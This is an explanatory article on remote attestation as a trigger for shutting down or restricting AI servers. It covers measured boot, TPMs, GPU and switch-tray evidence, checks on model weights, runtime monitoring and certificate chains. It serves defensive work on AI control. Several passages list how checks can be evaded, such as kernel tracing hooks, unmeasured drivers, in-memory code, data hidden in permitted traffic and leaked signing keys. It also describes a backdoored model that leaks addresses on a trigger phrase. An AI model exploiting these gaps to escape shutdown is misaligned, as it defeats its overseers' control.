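# Remote attestation as a trigger for shutting down or degrading AI systems

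## What remote attestation is and how it can trigger a shutdown

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a machine sends signed evidence of its hardware, firmware (the low-level code that starts a computer) and software to a remote party, which then decides whether to trust the machine. Network operators use it to keep compromised devices off their networks, and a bank can use it to refuse transactions with a system whose state it cannot verify. An AI server needs some things from outside before it can run a model, such as a decryption key, a credential or a supply of jobs. If the server's owners make these depend on passing attestation, a failed check can stop the system or restrict what it is allowed to do.

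RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* notes that in AI compliance work, "attestation" also means a documented assurance about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The kind that can trigger a shutdown is a cryptographic statement about what a machine is running.

### An altered server and a missing key

A company runs a language model on a server in its own building. The model's developer does not want the company to obtain the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), so it delivers them encrypted and leaves the decryption key with a separate key-release service. The server must request the key each time it starts.

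One night the server restarts with altered firmware, perhaps because an intruder changed it or a technician installed the wrong update. The server still boots, gathers its evidence and sends it off. The evidence includes a fingerprint of the firmware that doesn't match the approved one, so the service withholds the key. The server has power, working processors and a complete encrypted copy of the model on its disk, but it cannot run the model, even though nobody sent it a command to stop.

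The story is invented, but it follows a real design. NVIDIA, the chip maker, publishes a reference architecture in which models arrive fully encrypted and the workload can use them only after the key-release service has verified the evidence. *Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, an appendix to NVIDIA's documentation, includes the altered firmware as a test. The operator changes the firmware, the number of virtual processors, the disk image or the launch policy, and in each case the confidential virtual machine should not receive the key. (A confidential virtual machine is a kind of trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator.) The test plan shows what the design should do, but each operator still has to check whether its own installation does it.

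The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a general vocabulary for such arrangements. It goes by the name RATS, for Remote ATtestation procedureS, and Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set it out. Three roles do most of the work:

- The attester produces the evidence. In the story this is the server, or more exactly the confidential virtual machine on it.
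- The verifier judges the evidence against a policy and issues a result, the verdict.
- The relying party acts on the verdict. In the story this is the key-release service.

An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier that the attester's hardware can collect and sign evidence reliably. A reference value provider supplies the verifier with reference values, the measurements expected of an approved system. The verifier and the relying party each have an owner, usually an administrator, who writes the policy they apply. These policies determine which systems count as approved, so an attacker who can edit them can get an unapproved system accepted without forging any evidence.

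One organisation or program may fill several roles at once. *RFC 9334* describes a case similar to the one above, in which a device manufacturer wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from the customers who own the devices. A service run by the manufacturer both assesses the device and releases the model, or its key, only if attestation succeeds.

### Hashes, signatures and measured boot

The fingerprint in the story is a hash. A hash function takes an input of any length, such as a whole firmware image, and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one bit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output, or to find an input that produces a given output. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of firmware,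 software, configuration or data, recorded so that any change can be detected.

Measured boot means taking these measurements while the machine starts. Each piece of start-up code hashes the next piece and records the hash before handing over control. Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, which documents an open-source firmware for Arm processors, extends this from code to "critical data": debug settings, the state of the fuses that put a chip into secure mode, and counters that show whether the firmware is up to date. This data matters because a machine running approved code is still not in an approved state if its debugging port is open.

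The measurements need a home that later code cannot rewrite. On many machines this is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that used to be a separate chip and now often sits inside the processor. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, describe its registers. Some of them return to their starting value only when the machine loses power, and between one power-down and the next, software can change them in just one way, by an operation with the name "extend":

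new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || means joining two strings end to end. The register holds a single value that depends on every measurement so far and on their order.

Take a boot with three measured stages: firmware, bootloader (the program that finds and loads the operating system) and kernel (the core of the operating system). Fixed code in read-only memory starts things off by measuring the firmware. Starting from R0, the register passes through

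R1 = H(R0 || H(firmware))

R2 = H(R1 || H(bootloader))

R3 = H(R2 || H(kernel))

Real values are 64 hexadecimal digits long, so a toy rule shows the effect more clearly. In this example, "extend" means to multiply the old register value by 7, add the measurement, and keep the last two digits. The approved firmware, bootloader and kernel measure 41, 18 and 63, and the altered firmware measures 42.

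| Stage measured | Approved boot: measurement | Approved boot: register | Altered boot: measurement | Altered boot: register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | none | 00 | none | 00 |
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Bootloader | 18 | 05 | 18 | 12 |
| Kernel | 63 | 98 | 63 | 47 |

The bootloader and kernel are identical in both boots, but the final values differ (98 and 47) because each new value is calculated partly from the previous one.

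Under the toy rule, the altered firmware could bring the register back to 98. It controls the machine from the second stage on, so it could extend the register with 14 instead of the kernel's 63, and 7 × 12 + 14 = 98. A real register uses a cryptographic hash to prevent this. A suitable compensating value may well exist, but nobody has a practical way to find it. The firmware can't delete the 42 either, because the register has no delete operation.

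However, the altered firmware can record false measurements of whatever it loads next. For example, it could start a malicious kernel and report the number 63 for it. It cannot take back its own measurement, because the read-only code recorded that before the firmware ran. Birkholz and colleagues require that, in any layered design, a stage must not be able to alter the claims that an earlier stage collected about it. A verifier can therefore trust a mismatch in the firmware's measurement, but not the matching entries after it.

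Nothing measures the first code that runs. Trusted Firmware-A leaves its first stage out of the measurements and treats it as trusted because nobody can change it. Such a component, a small piece of hardware or fixed code, is called a root of trust. Everything else depends on it being correct, but a flaw in it does not show up in any register.

A single final value also shows only that something differed, not what. Thomas and colleagues warn that one opaque value for a whole system becomes unmanageable once operators update its parts piecemeal. The usual remedy is an event log, which lists the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection, since the verifier can run the listed measurements through the extend formula and check the result against the register.

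The register value then has to reach the verifier in a form that nobody can fake, which requires a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, describes a device with a unique built-in key pair, for which the vendor issues a certificate. The device signs its claims with the private key and sends them along with the certificate. When a TPM signs its register values, the result is called a "quote" (Arthur and Challener, *Platform Configuration Registers*).

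Ordinary software could also hold a signing key, but a compromised operating system that controlled the key could forge the report. The approved register values are not secret, so it could sign the values of a healthy machine, and the verifier would accept them. Thomas and colleagues consider reliable attestation without hardware support hopeless for this reason. Special hardware helps because it signs the values its registers actually contain, and the operating system cannot make it sign others.

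### Secure boot, monitoring and licences

People often confuse attestation with three neighbouring techniques, and the differences decide what a failed check can do.

Secure boot, also known as verified boot, works locally. Each stage checks the next against a policy, typically by its signature, and refuses to run it if the check fails. Measured boot runs the code regardless and records what ran. Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard*, the documentation of another open-source firmware project, explains that measured boot does not halt on an error because verification comes only after the whole system has started. In the story, secure boot might have kept the server from starting. It would not have helped if the altered firmware were an old release with a genuine vendor signature and a known vulnerability, unless the machine also blocked rollbacks. A remote verifier can raise its minimum version the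 day someone finds the vulnerability. Many machines use both techniques. Trusted Firmware-A, for example, measures each image after authenticating it.

Monitoring tracks behaviour, such as which processes start and which connections they open. Attestation of the kind described so far establishes the software's identity only at start-up, so a workload can pass at boot and later load unauthorised code or begin leaking data. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, regard this as the critical gap in current practice. Their draft, which MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, released for public comment in July, adds a runtime layer that gathers fresh evidence every 60 seconds by default, partly from behavioural sensors. This brings attestation closer to monitoring. Checks on the platform and the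 software image return only PASS or FAIL, but the runtime layer can also return ALERT, which notifies the operator of a deviation without removing the system's access. Spina, Warner and colleagues acknowledge that the runtime layer will not detect an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour.

An AI model running on approved hardware, with approved software and unmodified weights, passes attestation even if it does something harmful. Attestation can establish that the model is the one somebody approved, but other methods are needed to judge whether approving it was wise.

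An operating licence is a signed, limited permission that a chip needs in order to work, or to work at full speed. Unlike attestation, which describes a system's present state, it authorises future use. An issuer may require attestation before it signs a licence, but it could also sign one just because the customer has paid. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down, even if it is in perfect condition.

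### A report needs something to act on it

Attestation does not stop attacks by itself. Thomas and colleagues write that it "discloses rather than defeats" them, and reports them to whoever needs to know. The altered server still booted and would have run any unencrypted program on its disk. The Trusted Computing Group says that a verifier must have privileges that it grants or withholds depending on the result, and that results merely logged where nobody looks have no effect on security.

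A shutdown therefore also requires an enforcement point, a component that withholds something the system needs, such as a key, a credential, a network route or power. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes one in routine use. The service that assigns work in Google's data centres challenges a machine before scheduling anything on it. If the machine passes, it receives jobs, user data and short-lived credentials, and without those credentials a job can do little of significance over the network. If it fails, it gets no customer work until it passes a later check. Spina and colleagues make the same division between an "appraiser", which produces the verdict, and an "enterprise validator", which revokes access to keys, blocks traffic or raises an alarm.

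The enforcement point has to be outside the control of the machine that is reporting. If the server's own software were responsible for switching it off after a FAIL, the firmware that caused the FAIL would already be running the machine and could skip the instruction. The shutdown would still work after an honest mistake, such as the technician's wrong update, but not against the intruder.

An enforcement mechanism can sit on the same circuit board as the software it polices, as long as the software cannot reach it. In one use case that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a watchdog timer inside a protected component such as a TPM must receive regular, fresh attestation results about the health of the device around it. If the results stop coming, the timer forces a reboot, with the aim of returning the device to a known good state. This is a dead man's switch, a mechanism that acts when an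 expected message does not arrive. The appraiser, which judges the evidence, can also be close to the software. Spina and colleagues place it inside the TEE or right beside it, so that raw evidence such as kernel memory layouts stays there and only the signed result goes to the party that enforces.

Anyone who can block a stop command can keep the system running. Withholding what the system needs to run avoids this problem. *RFC 9334* describes two routes for the verifier's verdict. In the "background-check model", the relying party forwards the attester's evidence to the verifier and gets the verdict back directly. In the "passport model", the attester collects the verdict and carries it to the relying party itself, so it could discard a FAIL. Doing so wouldn't help it, because the relying party by default treats the attester as non-compliant until an authentic, satisfactory result arrives.

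Withholding a key has a weakness too, because it can't stop a server that has already decrypted the weights. In the story, the server needed the key because a restart had wiped the decrypted weights from its memory. If an intruder had taken over the running server, the weights would already have been there, and refusing to release the key again would have changed nothing until the next boot. In NVIDIA's test plan, the expected result when a model provider disables a key is likewise that decryption fails "during boot or startup". Stopping work in progress requires something that the system has to keep renewing or that an outside party can cut off.

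### Safe states

Someone should choose in advance what condition the system will be in after enforcement. A safe state is the condition a system is put in after a failure because it is judged the least harmful available. It does not have to be "off". Birkholz and colleagues mention reduced access or privileges, removal from service, and a flag for repair. The server without its key is in one safe state, powered up but unable to run the model. Google's failed machines enter another, in which a repair system receives an alert and automatically tries to reinstall their software.

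Which response is "least harmful" depends on what the system was doing. Shutting down a chatbot for an evening inconveniences its users. *RFC 9334* describes dangerous physical equipment, such as a chemical process or a power grid, that accepts commands only from controllers that pass attestation. Refusing a compromised controller is clearly right, but it leaves the equipment without a controller, and the attestation evidence can't show whether that is better.

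### From measurement to safe state

Attestation-triggered shutdown is thus a chain of six links, and each rests on a condition that the others cannot supply.

| Link | What happens | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Each stage hashes the next and extends a register. | The root of trust is sound, and the measurements cover the part that changed. |
| Sign | Protected hardware signs the register values. | Nobody else can use the signing key. |
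| Bind | The signature also covers details that tie the evidence to one machine, one connection and one moment. | The evidence cannot have come from a healthier machine or an earlier day. |
| Judge | The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues PASS, ALERT or FAIL. | The reference values describe a system that deserves approval. |
| Enforce | An enforcement point grants or withholds something. | The system needs that thing and has no other source of it. |
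| Enter a safe state | The system stops, or carries on with less. | The chosen state really does less harm than continuing. |

The third link commonly relies on a nonce, a number used once, which the verifier sends with its request. The attester's hardware includes the nonce in the data it signs, so the verifier can reject old evidence, which cannot contain the new number.

If one of the first four conditions fails, the result may be a false pass, which is a PASS for a system that should have failed. A false alarm is a FAIL for a system that should have passed. It can happen without an attacker, for example when an engineer ships a legitimate firmware update and nobody adds its measurement to the reference values. A FAIL without an attacker can also be correct, since a faulty update can leave a machine running something its owner never intended. Google reports that bugs in software rollouts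 cause most of its attestation failures.

Attestation can also fail because the verifier is down or unreachable, so there is no verdict. *RFC 9334* counts this as a separate kind of failure from a negative result from the verifier or a rejection by the relying party. The operator has to decide in advance whether the system will then fail closed, which stops service, or fail open, which lets it continue. NVIDIA's test plan has the workload fail closed when the key service is unavailable. A healthy server that restarts during such an outage is left switched on without a key, as the altered server was.

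## What gets measured in an AI server and its model

A failed check can stop a server only if some component measured the part that changed. In the story of the altered server, the change was in the firmware, which the machine measures at every start. An intruder or a careless technician could also change many other parts of an AI server, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computing, the small controllers that manage the circuit boards, the operating system, the model's weights, and the filters and instructions meant to keep the model safe. No single component measures all of these. Each layer produces evidence in its own way, and some changes at the boundary between two layers are measured by neither.

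### The main processor and the GPU

The main processor's TEE measures the confidential virtual machine. In Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a protected Intel module hashes the virtual machine's image as the host creates it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAL\*M* that the evidence covers that image, the module itself and a field that the running software can fill with its own data. Spina and colleagues also want the evidence to show the firmware version, so that a verifier can reject an outdated release, and to show that nobody has enabled the debugging interfaces since the machine started.

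This evidence does not cover the GPU's own processors, memory and firmware. Intel (2026) describes the GPU as an incomplete TEE that depends on the main processor's TEE to establish trust in it and manage the data flowing to it. A verifier therefore needs evidence from both the GPU and the main processor, with nonces that tie the two reports together.

NVIDIA's GPUs have had a confidential-computing mode since the Hopper generation, and it continues in Blackwell and Rubin, according to the software company Red Hat. In this mode, the GPU keeps code and data in a protected region of its memory and blocks the host from reading it. The mode also encrypts the link to the main processor and, on a machine with several GPUs, the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). However, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint,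 Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the host could still read most of the metadata accompanying commands between the main processor and the GPU. A GPU with good firmware can still run with the mode off, so the evidence has to include both the firmware and the mode.

Gu and colleagues also analyzed the attestation evidence of an H100, a Hopper GPU. The attestation report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one measured component, such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver (the software through which the operating system controls the GPU) and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses those version numbers to fetch NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values, then compares the records with those values. In Intel's sample output, the result for each GPU includes its model, whether debugging is disabled, whether secure boot is on, and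 whether the measurements match.

The records also cover the hardware's configuration. When NVIDIA's repair procedure permanently disables a faulty memory channel, the GPU's measurements change. NVIDIA warns that attestation with some older drivers then fails, even though the GPU is healthy.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the 64 records cover everything that matters, because most of the GPU's firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They also scanned the GPU's control registers from the host. With the confidential mode on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what all of them do. A verifier can establish that a GPU matches NVIDIA's reference values, but it has to trust NVIDIA about much of what those values represent.

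The name "Driver" measurements can mislead, because an NVIDIA GPU's attestation does not directly check the driver, which runs on the main processor. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified NVIDIA driver and finding that the GPU's attestation still passed. The reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

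This gap is serious because the driver negotiates the keys that protect data passing between the main processor and the GPU. The user concluded that the main processor's side would have to measure the driver. An operator who relies on the GPU's report alone can get a false pass even if nobody has forged anything.

### A switch tray and the SPDM protocol

Other components in a rack of GPUs can also interfere with a model or with the evidence about it. One example is the switch tray in NVIDIA's GB200 rack system, which holds the chips that connect the GPUs to each other. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists which components take measurements and what they measure.

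| Measuring component | What it measures | How it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust for the board management controller | The controller's software image | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | The file that sets the chip's circuits | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the tray's own processor | The processor's start-up firmware (UEFI) | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the NVSwitch chips | The switch chips' firmware | SPDM |
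| TPM attached to the tray's processor | The switch operating system's bootloaders and some UEFI settings | TPM quote |

SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a standard set of messages with which one device asks another for its certificates and signed measurements. The device that asks is the requester, and the device that reports is the responder. On the switch tray, the requester is the board management controller, or BMC, a small computer that administrators use to manage the hardware over a separate network connection. A check of the NVSwitch firmware goes like this:

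1. The remote verifier logs in to the BMC, names the component and supplies a nonce.
2. The BMC sends an SPDM request for measurements to the root of trust beside the switch chip.
3. The root of trust returns a numbered list of measurements and signs it together with the nonce.
4. The verifier collects the list from the BMC, checks the signature and certificates, and compares the entries with NVIDIA's reference values.

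The BMC thus relays the evidence about every component, including itself. An intruder who controlled the BMC could withhold a report but not rewrite it, because each root of trust keeps its own signing key.

The entries in an SPDM list can differ considerably. For the ConnectX-8 network card, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists a plain version number, a hash of updatable firmware and a hash of the firmware's configuration. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, the numbering of the entries can change with a firmware update, so a verifier has to read the structure from the reference values published with each release.

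Each protected component on the switch tray stores two copies of its firmware. The root of trust measures both, so an altered spare copy shows up in the measurements before the component starts from it. The root of trust also reports on its own firmware.

Other changes go undetected by design. NVIDIA leaves serial numbers and other machine-specific details out of the reference values, and instructs verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. The inventory also ends at the bootloaders and has no entry for the switch's running operating system, so a PASS for the tray covers only how it started.

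### Operating system, containers and safety settings

The draft framework by Spina and colleagues has a layer for the software image above the firmware. On Linux, much of the evidence comes from the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that logs a hash of each program, library and kernel module as the system loads it. IMA can cover the GPU driver, which the GPU's own report omits, if the driver's hash is among the reference values.

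AI software usually arrives in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. The draft calls for a SHA-256 hash of each container image, a signature from the organisation that built it, and a signed list of its components. The verifier compares that list with the IMA log to find missing or undeclared components.

The draft requires the operator to define the measured set explicitly, so that deviations from it can be detected. A file outside the set can change without affecting the verdict, as long as the system does not execute it.

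Safety settings are easy to leave out of the measurements because a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) or a list of filter rules may be just a text file. Deleting one line could disable a filter without changing any program on the server. The draft therefore has the system hash these files when it loads them and include the hashes in the reference values. If an intruder empties the filter list, the server fails attestation at its next start and the key service can withhold the model's key.

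Some developers write their filters into the application's source code instead. The container's hash then covers the filters, but a mismatch shows only that something in the container differs. Spina and colleagues recommend putting filters in separate files, so that a verifier can tell a changed filter from a routine software update.

For retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, the draft also calls for a signed list of permitted document collections and databases. The list shows where the model may look, but a permitted source can still contain false or malicious content.

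### Four ways to check model weights

The simplest check on a weights file is to hash the whole file and compare the result with a reference value. A match proves that the file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier. The server has to finish this check before it can use any of the file, and it has to keep the data in protected memory from then on, because reading the file from disk again may return different data.

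A hash tree removes the need to process the whole file at once. The publisher splits the file into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. For four blocks with hashes h1 to h4,

root = H( H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4) )

To check block 3, the server hashes the block, joins the result with h4, hashes again, joins that with the stored value of H(h1 || h2), and hashes once more. If the result equals the trusted root, the block is genuine. The work grows slowly with file size. A file of 128 gibibytes (about 137 GB) has 131,072 blocks of one mebibyte, and checking any one takes only 17 stored hashes. The server can check each block whenever it reads it, so it can detect changes made to the disk after start-up. Linux's dm-verity uses the same technique for whole disks.

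Neither method shows where the file came from. To show that, the publisher signs a manifest, a list of the model's files with their hashes. Spina and colleagues include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model works on. A different tokenizer can change the model's output even if the weights are correct. A valid signature proves that the holder of the publisher's key approved the listed files, but the server still has to hash its own files to check that they match the manifest. The signature remains valid even if the publisher later finds a fault in that version.

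The fourth method is authenticated encryption, which the draft calls AEAD. The publisher encrypts the weights with a secret key, and the encryption also produces a short tag that depends on the key and every byte of the weights. During decryption, the server recomputes the tag. If anyone has changed the encrypted file, the tags differ and decryption fails. Nobody without the key has a practical way to make a matching tag.

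| Method | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | The file equals the one that produced the reference value. | Who made it, and whether it changes after the check |
| Hash tree | The blocks read so far belong to the file with the trusted root. | Who made it, and the state of blocks not yet read |
| Publisher's signature | The key holder approved these files. | Whether the publisher has since withdrawn them |
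| Authenticated encryption | Someone with the secret key produced this encrypted data. | Which version it is, unless the key or a recorded hash identifies one |

Spina and colleagues choose authenticated encryption because weight files can exceed 100 GB. They judge that hashing so much data at start-up, as IMA does with programs, would cause an unacceptable delay. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte a second, a single pass over 100 GB takes 100 seconds. Authenticated encryption also has to process every byte, but a server that receives encrypted weights must decrypt them anyway, so it can check them without a separate pass.

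They consider the assurance equivalent to that of a hash. This seems right only under some conditions, because many systems may hold the same secret key, and any of them could produce a different file that decrypts without an error. An older, withdrawn version encrypted under the same key would also decrypt. The draft calls for a hash of the encrypted file as evidence, which would let a verifier tell the versions apart.

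AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, can handle at most about 69 GB in one message, so the publisher has to split a larger file into pieces. The tags must then also cover each piece's position and the total number of pieces. Otherwise an attacker could reorder the pieces or leave some out.

For shutdown, authenticated encryption has an advantage over the other three methods because a server that cannot decrypt the weights has no model to run. When a server finds a wrong hash, some program must still act on it. If the weights are public and unencrypted, this advantage disappears, and a hash tree is probably the better choice.

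Correct weights do not guarantee a correct computation. An AI chip receives a model as a sequence of tasks, such as multiplying two matrices or copying data, and software on the host normally supplies that sequence. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues point out in *GUARDAIN* that a malicious host could insert its own task, such as one that copies the weights out. Their system, built on a Huawei AI chip, encrypts and authenticates the weights, the data and the programs for each operation, and checks the whole task sequence before execution begins. It slowed text generation by 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for one with 8 billion. Their design trusts only the chip, whereas NVIDIA's also depends on a TEE in the main processor.

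### Changes after the measurement

A server can pass all of these checks and still be compromised an hour later. The TEE keeps out the host and its administrators, but it doesn't prevent changes from inside the virtual machine. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program running there, the start-up measurements don't change, so a PASS based on them doesn't change either.

To narrow this gap, Spina and colleagues add runtime evidence about the kernel and the application's behaviour. Attackers can redirect entries in the system call table, which the kernel uses to find the code for each service a program requests, so the measuring software repeatedly hashes the table. In their draft, they admit or imply that each kind of evidence can be evaded.

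| Runtime evidence | What a deviation can reveal | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the kernel's call and interrupt tables, and a list of its modules | Redirected calls or an unauthorised module | Hooks attached through the kernel's own tracing functions |
| IMA log of newly loaded files | An unauthorised program or library | Scripts loaded dynamically and code generated in memory |
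| Record of program starts | An unexpected command shell | Actions inside a program that is already running |
| Record of outgoing connections | Contact with an address not on the list | Data hidden in permitted traffic or in its timing |
| Profile of calls to the kernel | Unusual activity by a known program | An attacker who keeps to the usual pattern |

The entry on dynamically loaded code poses the most difficulty for AI. Much of the software that runs models is written in Python, an interpreted language. IMA may record the interpreter, a compiled program with a stable hash, but miss a script that the interpreter fetches later. Other AI software compiles new code in memory while it runs, so there is no file for IMA to hash. The draft proposes supplementing IMA with behavioural monitoring for such workloads. This helps if the new code starts an unexpected program or opens a forbidden connection,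 but it may miss code that only changes how the model answers.

The gap is wider on the GPU. The weights stay in its memory while the model runs, but the draft's runtime list doesn't include measuring them repeatedly. Evidence about GPU behaviour, such as memory access patterns, depends on the vendor's telemetry, which the draft describes as unstandardised. Authenticated encryption shows that the weights were correct when they were decrypted. After that, the operator relies on the TEE's isolation and on the software inside it working as intended.

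Spina and colleagues require a system to publish the limits of its measuring technique along with its results. For instance, a system that does not look for hooks in the kernel's tracing functions must disclose that. The relying party then learns which changes a PASS cannot rule out, though those changes can still go undetected.

### An approved model that does harm

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on old conversations that nobody has inspected. Some of them teach the model to give out a customer's address whenever a message contains a certain phrase. An engineer hashes the finished weights, signs the manifest and adds the hash to the reference values. Every server that loads the model passes attestation at every layer, so the key service releases the key, and the model starts leaking addresses on its first day.

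Every part of the attestation chain has worked correctly, and the harmful model passes because the reference values describe it. If another engineer then corrects the weights but forgets to register the new hash, the corrected model will fail attestation and the harmful one will still pass.

Harm can also begin without any change to the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text. The weights, programs and filter files still have their approved hashes. Spina and colleagues write that infrastructure attestation cannot address prompt injection or training data poisoning.

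Runtime evidence will catch some of this behaviour. A model that tries to send data to an unlisted address would trigger the check on outgoing connections, whatever the reason, but a harmful answer sent to a user through the normal channel would not trigger any check.

The draft does allow for outside monitoring services that look for changes in a model's output. An operator may submit their signals as runtime evidence, though the draft leaves the format to a later revision. With such a monitor, harmful behaviour could in principle lead to a FAIL and a shutdown, but the monitor would have to detect the harm. Attestation could only show that the approved monitor was running and transmit its result securely.

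### Attesting how a model was trained and tested

Some researchers have tried to extend attestation beyond a model's identity. In property attestation, a TEE runs an operation such as training or testing and signs a record of its inputs and outputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system does this for large language models on an Intel TDX server with an NVIDIA H100.

To attest a test score, a program inside the TEE loads the model, the tokenizer and the test questions, runs the test, and computes the score. It hashes these three inputs and the score, and puts the hashes in the field of the TDX evidence that software can fill. The evidence also includes the measurement of the program itself and the GPU's report. A third party who trusts the program can then conclude, without seeing the model, that it obtained this score on this test set.

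Training data poses a difficulty, because it may not fit in protected memory. The training program then reads records from an unprotected disk, in random order, and someone could alter a record between an initial check and its use. The system therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. The extend formula for registers would not work here, since it gives a different result for each order. The researchers use a multiset hash instead:

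MSH(M) = product over all records b of h(b)^(count of b)

Here M is the collection of records, h turns each record into a number, and the numbers are multiplied in a finite number system, where results wrap around. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and results wrap around at 11, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 whatever the order of multiplication. To prevent an attacker from swapping records, the program hashes each one together with its position in the dataset.

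The cost depends heavily on where the data is. Computing statistics on a collection of books took 339 minutes with the data in protected memory, and measuring added about four seconds. With the data on disk, the time rose from 332 to 577 minutes, an increase of 74%. The operator has to do this only once for each dataset, as Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, argues in its defence. His figures for other operations are much lower:

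| Operation | Overhead, data in protected memory | Overhead, data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.01% | 5.66% |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | 0.09% to 0.18% | 0.72% to 1.35% |
| Testing | 0.12% to 2.60% | 0.17% to 10.11% |

The comparison is with the same work in a TEE without the extra measuring, so it leaves out the overhead of the TEE itself. The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. It needs no trusted hardware, but Asokan cites about 13 minutes to prove one language model inference and about 15 minutes for each training step.

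An operator could build such evidence into a shutdown policy, for example by having the key service release a key only for a model whose hash appears in an attested safety test with a high enough score. The address-leaking model would then fail only if the test happened to include the trigger phrase. Attestation makes it much harder to lie about a test result, but somebody still has to choose a test that finds the harm.

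The evidence about training data has a similar weakness. It identifies the dataset, but someone must still examine what is in it. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their security claims.

The experiments were also small. The model trained had 124 million parameters, the largest one fine-tuned had 8 billion, and everything ran on one GPU. Training a leading model takes many thousands of GPUs, each of which would have to supply its own evidence, so the measured overheads give little guidance on the overhead at that scale.

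## The signing key and the hardware that protects it

A verifier accepts a server's measurements only because the key that signed them should exist in a single chip. Anyone with a copy of that key could sign any measurements they liked.

### How a chip gets its key

Some manufacturers give a chip a finished key pair at the factory. On server processors, the key instead comes from a secret inside the chip. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the vendor knows either the key or the secret behind it, which allows it to issue a certificate for the key. The key also changes with every update to the trusted firmware. In simplified form,

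attestation key = KDF(chip secret, firmware version)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a calculation that is impractical to reverse. A chip derives the same key each time unless its firmware changes, and a firmware update gives it a new one. AMD calls its key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key.

A certificate is a short document containing a public key, a description of its owner, and the signature of an authority that vouches that the key belongs to that owner. To check the signature, the verifier needs the authority's own public key, which may come in another certificate from a higher authority. The chain ends at a root certificate, which is signed by its own owner. Anyone can sign their own certificate, so the verifier has to get the root certificate separately, for example by having it built into its software.

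NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* sets out the chain for the TPM in the switch tray described earlier. A CA is a certificate authority.

| Key | Who certifies it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Identity Root CA | Itself | Common root, which a central NVIDIA service stores and manages |
| TPM Identity CA | The root CA | Certifies the authorities at the factories; NVIDIA keeps it at its headquarters |
| Provisioning facility CA | The TPM Identity CA | Certifies individual devices; NVIDIA has several, at its manufacturing facilities |
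| Initial Attestation Key | A provisioning facility CA | Signs the quotes; the private half is in the TPM |
| Endorsement Key | The TPM's manufacturer | Decrypts only; proves possession of the TPM |

A verifier checks a quote from the top down:

1. It uses the root's public key to check the TPM Identity CA's certificate.
2. It uses the key in that certificate to check the facility's certificate.
3. It uses the facility's key to check the certificate of the attestation key.
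4. It uses the attestation key to check the quote.

Only the last step concerns the state of the tray. The others establish that NVIDIA vouches for the key. Intermediate authorities let factories certify trays without access to NVIDIA's root key, so a break-in at one factory exposes only that factory's authority.

The endorsement key is outside this chain. If someone encrypts a random number with its public half, only the TPM with the private half can recover the number. A manufacturer can use this to confirm that a TPM is genuine before it certifies an attestation key.

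### What a PASS is worth if an assumption is false

Even if every signature is valid, a PASS depends on some assumptions that the signatures can't confirm.

Attestation depends above all on the private signing key never having left the chip. If that key has leaked, a PASS shows only that somebody has it. The company in the opening story could write a report describing the approved firmware, sign it on an ordinary computer, and receive the key to the model's weights. The nonce would not prevent this, because anyone with the signing key can sign new evidence that includes the new number. Nobody could use attestation to shut the system down either, because every later check would also pass.

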